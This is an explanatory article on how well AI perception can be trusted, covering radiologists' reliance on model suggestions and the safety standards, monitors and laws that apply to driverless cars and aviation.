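Radiologists who check a machine's answer do not always catch its mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a South Korean study in which ten readers judged 100 chest cases with suggestions from language models. Better-written explanations multiplied the odds that a reader would accept a wrong suggestion by 1.71, while expertise multiplied them by 0.54. If a reader would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, better-written explanations would raise that to about 42%, and expertise would lower it to about 19%. Language models write fluently whether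 or not they are right, so a well-written explanation is a poor sign that the diagnosis is correct.

Relying on a machine may also weaken a doctor's own skill. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). When they worked without it, the rate at which they found precancerous growths had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is large enough to take seriously.

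Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, has a similar worry about RADAR. In the reading test, RADAR raised doctors' sensitivity by 10% and cut their reading time by 31%. But Xiao told 新智元 that young doctors who write near-expert reports with AI fall back to their old level without it. Xiao wants doctors to judge each scan first, then see the machine's answer and work out the reasons for any differences.

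### When two readers are better than one

A second reader can help only on cases the first gets wrong. Suppose a radiologist and a machine each misread 20 of 100 scans. If they share 18 of those errors, the machine can correct at most two. If they share eight, it can correct up to 12, but it also misreads 12 scans that the radiologist read correctly.

A radiologist who always deferred to the machine would therefore gain nothing. One who accepted nine of the 12 good corrections and only three of the 12 bad ones would cut the errors from 20 to 14. Low error consistency makes an improvement possible, but someone still has to recognise whether the radiologist or the machine is right.

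A fixed rule can replace that judgement, with the same trade-off as when a car combines a camera and a radar. In the screening example, suppose a second reader is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated errors. Recalling everyone flagged by either reader would find four or five more cancers but nearly double the false alarms, to about 970. Recalling only people flagged by both would cut the false alarms to about 25 but miss nine or ten cancers instead of five.

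Disagreement between a network and radiologists can also be a reason to use a better test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, a network picked out women as high-risk although radiologists had found nothing on their mammograms. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among those who then had an MRI scan as among those who did not. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the network selects, but it does not show that the network selects them better than a simpler method would, such as one based on age or breast density.

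Two readers must also work independently for their errors to stay different. A radiologist who sees the machine's answer first may copy its mistakes, as a driver may come to rely on an automated car. Xiao's order of work avoids this but saves little time, because the doctor still reads every scan in full. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes an editorial in which Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue for giving AI and radiologists separate tasks. MASAI gave the network a separate task, sorting the mammograms on its own, but also showed radiologists the network's marks. The trial did not test which of the two led them to the extra cancers.

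## What safety standards require of learned perception

A radiologist can check a network's answer before anyone acts on it, but a driverless car acts on its perception immediately. Its maker therefore has to show in advance that the perception is good enough for the road. The car industry's older method, functional safety, deals mainly with broken parts and software errors, and does little about a camera system that works as designed but fails to detect a child.

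### Failures without a fault

ISO 26262, the automotive industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. If a camera cable comes loose or a memory chip corrupts a number, the car has to detect the fault and respond safely, for instance by switching to a backup. Engineers can estimate how often such parts fail and plan for those failures.

A camera system can miss a child in a dark coat without having a fault. The lens, chip and software all do what their designers specified, but training has produced weights that give the image a low score for "pedestrian". ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, according to a separate standard, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022).

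ISO 21448 covers hazards that can occur even when no part of the system has failed. They come from gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers left out, or from technical limits, such as the range of a sensor. Uber's car in Tempe had both problems. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept changing how it classified the pedestrian.

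The standard applies to everything from driver assistance to full automation and covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. One of its examples is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free system. It excludes cyberattacks, so a printed pattern that hides a stop sign from the detector falls under ISO/SAE 21434 instead, even though the failure is in the same network.

### A pedestrian with a bicycle at dusk

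Suppose a company is developing a driverless taxi and wants to know whether the taxi will avoid a person pushing a bicycle across the road at dusk. ISO 21448 provides a method for answering this but no pass marks, so the numbers in this example are invented.

The company first defines the operational design domain as city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain, at any hour, including dusk. It could exclude dusk, but the taxi would then have to recognise fading light and end its trip safely every evening.

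The hazard is that the taxi fails to brake for someone in its path. The company has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and ISO suggests deriving a limit from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres. The choice is partly moral, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

Engineers then look for triggering conditions. The bicycle hides part of the person's legs and changes their outline. Low light adds noise to the image, and an oncoming car's headlights add glare. Most bicycles in the training data probably have riders and travel along the lane, while this one crosses it at walking pace. The detector may fail only when several of these conditions occur together.

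For each one, the company can improve the system, restrict it or, if there is a driver, hand over control. It might add training pictures of people pushing bicycles, fit a radar, or limit the taxi to 40 km/h at dusk. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the lower speed would cut the stopping distance from about 21 metres to 14.

The method sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

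| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The person crosses under a street lamp, and the taxi brakes in every test | Headlights behind the person hide them in tests until the taxi is too close |
| Unknown | The bicycle has a child seat, which nobody has tested, but the taxi would brake | The bicycle has reflective bags, which nobody has tested, and the detector would take it for a road sign |

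The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known scenarios, engineers test sensing, planning and braking separately and then test the whole vehicle. The number of tests grows quickly as conditions are combined. Six levels of light, five kinds of clothing, four positions of the bicycle, five walking speeds, four car speeds and three kinds of weather make 7,200 tests, and one more condition with five values makes 36,000. Simulation can cover many of them, but only if the network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones.

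Unknown scenarios are harder, because engineers first have to find them, partly by driving long distances in ordinary traffic. ISO gives the example of a target of a set number of test-driving hours without hazardous behaviour. Rarer harms require longer test drives, just as measuring deaths in Waymo's fleet requires more miles than measuring more common harms.

Test drives can also give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose the taxis have 2,000 encounters in which perception performs badly, and engineers sort them by cause. If 30 causes have appeared only once, the chance that the next such encounter has a new cause is about

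30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate. It assumes that the taxis keep driving in the same mix of conditions, so it no longer holds when they move to a new city or drive in snow for the first time. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes.

The 2022 edition of the standard added a chapter on the maker's duty to watch for new problems after release. Waymo's cars, for example, kept entering closed freeway lanes after an update meant to prevent this.

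The 2022 edition is still current. A revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026).

### Training data and safety cases

A learned system raises a further problem, because its training data partly serve as its specification, which for ordinary software is written down. If only 40 of a million training pictures show someone pushing a bicycle at dusk, the company has barely specified how the network should respond to such people.

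ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of safety, with a focus on machine learning. The draft circulated in August 2024 has a separate clause on data and gives guidance on metrics, thresholds and system design.

Adding pictures is not enough if they contain a shortcut feature. The pneumonia network had plenty of X-rays but learned to recognise the hospital. If most pictures of pushed bicycles came from one city, a network could learn to recognise that city's streets instead. Test pictures also have to be independent of the training pictures. If frames from the same video end up in both sets, the network may score well on the test because it has already seen the same people, yet do badly on new ones.

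ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publication.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published the first edition, and a third edition in 2023 added self-driving trucks. The standard requires a safety case, which *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment.

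For the taxi, the main claim might be that it will hit people pushing bicycles no more often than the chosen limit. That depends on several smaller claims: the detector finds such people at least 40 metres away, the software predicts their path, and the brakes respond in time. Each needs its own evidence. A high average detection rate across video frames is not enough to support the first, because all the missed frames could show the same person.

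Writing out a safety case can show that evidence is missing. A safety case for Uber's Tempe tests, for example, would have needed evidence that operators watched the road, and the company had hardly looked for any.

A safety case can still be wrong, especially if its writers look only for evidence that supports it. The scope of UL 4600, UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, states that the standard's requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and that design teams are expected to add hazards missing from its lists.

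*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for cars that monitor the road themselves, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. ISO 21448 does apply to such cars, but that doesn't make it sufficient on its own.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A safety case may rely on a runtime monitor to catch the main network's errors. Tesla's monitor checks whether the cameras have a good enough view. Another kind checks whether an image resembles the training data, because a network can also fail on a clear image of something new.

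The network's own label scores are a poor guide. The usual formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known labels, so an object that fits none of the labels can still receive a high probability for one of them. Many monitors therefore look at activity inside the network. For a single unit, the simplest measure is

distance = |z − μ| / σ

where z is the unit's response to the new image, μ is its average response to the training images and σ is their typical spread around that average. If the average is 4 and the spread 0.5, a response of 7 is six spreads away, which suggests that the image is unusual. Real monitors combine many units. Others compare several networks and raise an alarm when they disagree.

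Unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign that a network will get an image wrong. The best networks classified many of the strange pictures in LAION-C correctly, while the pneumonia network could misclassify an ordinary X-ray. A monitor that uses the main network's features can also miss the same errors. If those features make a gap between two cones look like open road, the monitor may not flag the error. Comparing several networks helps less when they were trained on the same photographs.

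False alarms are a further problem. Suppose perception fails in one scene in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of the failures but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other scenes. In a million scenes there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car has three or four false alarms an hour and a real failure about once every 28 hours.

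Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more failures. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the monitor's scores for good and failed scenes follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate (%) | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms per million scenes | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5 |
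| 0.01 | 60 | 100 | 37 |

The best threshold depends on what the car does after an alarm. Slowing slightly for a few seconds does little harm, so even the first setting could be worthwhile, and it would miss only five failures per million scenes. Stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so a car that responds this way needs a threshold that produces far fewer false alarms.

The 95% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate above are assumptions, because neither the 2026 stop-sign test nor NHTSA's findings on Tesla's monitor give those rates for normal traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a March 2026 Chinese submission to the United Nations vehicle forum on estimating this kind of risk while a car is driving.

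### European Union law

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). The instructions must state how accurate the systems are. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and to inconsistencies in their surroundings, and where appropriate, providers must protect them against adversarial images.

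These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems placed on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

The Act applies directly to medical devices, so from August 2028 a new network for reading mammograms will normally have to meet Article 15. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account in its rules for each industry, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That obligation has applied since 27 July 2026. Separate European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable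 safety risks.

Nobody has yet settled what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

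### United Nations rules and US practice

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules come in two texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

The UN's driverless-vehicle regulation for countries that approve vehicles is not yet in force, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

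Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a recorder for safety data and continuous monitoring after release. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. China is preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

The draft also required a driving system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This is a higher standard than the average driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average traffic, Waymo's 82% advantage over average traffic would shrink to 64% over careful drivers.

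The rules leave it to manufacturers to show how they meet the careful-driver standard. A proposed guidance text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general point of comparison for any technology and gives no method of comparison preference over another. Two companies could therefore pass by comparing their systems with quite different hypothetical drivers.

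The United States does not require federal approval before a car goes on sale. NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through crash reports, investigations and recalls, as it has with Tesla and Waymo. States can add their own limits, such as California's freeway ban. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the draft global text to inform the US position. The United States supports the text, but NHTSA would have to adopt it through rulemaking before it bound manufacturers there.

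### The stricter approach in aviation

Aviation regulators expect much more evidence before a system enters service. For large aircraft, each kind of failure that would destroy the plane must usually occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. US roads have about one death per three million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 mph, which is more than 300 times that limit.

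Ordinary aircraft software meets such limits partly because engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. They cannot trace a network's weights this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, control the training process and provide evidence that the network will perform adequately on new data from the same conditions. EASA began with systems that assist a human crew or work alongside one, and left more autonomous systems for later.

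This would be hard to copy on the road, because a taxi can meet almost anything in a street, while a camera that looks for a runway has a fairly narrow task. But the company in the taxi example could follow the same order of work, deciding which kinds of dusk and pedestrian its data had to represent before it collected any pictures.

### Human-like vision or measured harm

Some people argue that we shouldn't trust a machine until it sees as people do. The best reason is that no test covers every situation, and if a system used the same cues as people, it might cope with surprises, such as the shower of confetti, as well as they do.

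As a general requirement, however, this would be too strict in some cases and too weak in others. It could keep a fleet like Waymo's off city streets despite its injury record, or admit a system that low sun blinds as easily as it blinds a person. Nobody has shown that agreement with people on distorted photographs predicts safety on the road, so a regulator would not know what score to require.

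The injury rate is the right measure of a service's overall effect, but it is known only after the service has exposed people to the risk. It also applies only to the roads and software that produced it, as Waymo's trouble on freeways illustrates. These limits count against the view that a low enough injury rate is all that matters.

None of these standards and laws requires a machine to see as people do. ISO 21448 comes closer to the second view, since a company can take its risk limit from accident statistics, but it also requires an analysis of causes. It also covers the danger of a system behaving in ways people don't expect. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 allow any well-supported argument. The United Nations rules compare a system's driving with that of a careful person, regardless of how the system sees. The AI Act requires accuracy and robustness without comparing machines to people. US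 federal practice relies most on harm that has already occurred, and EASA relies most on evidence about how developers built the system.

Similarity to human vision matters more when a driver supervises the car, and the maker should test whether drivers can anticipate where the car's vision will fail. A driverless taxi has no supervisor on board. A person pushing a bicycle ahead of it needs it to brake in time, whether or not it correctly identifies them.
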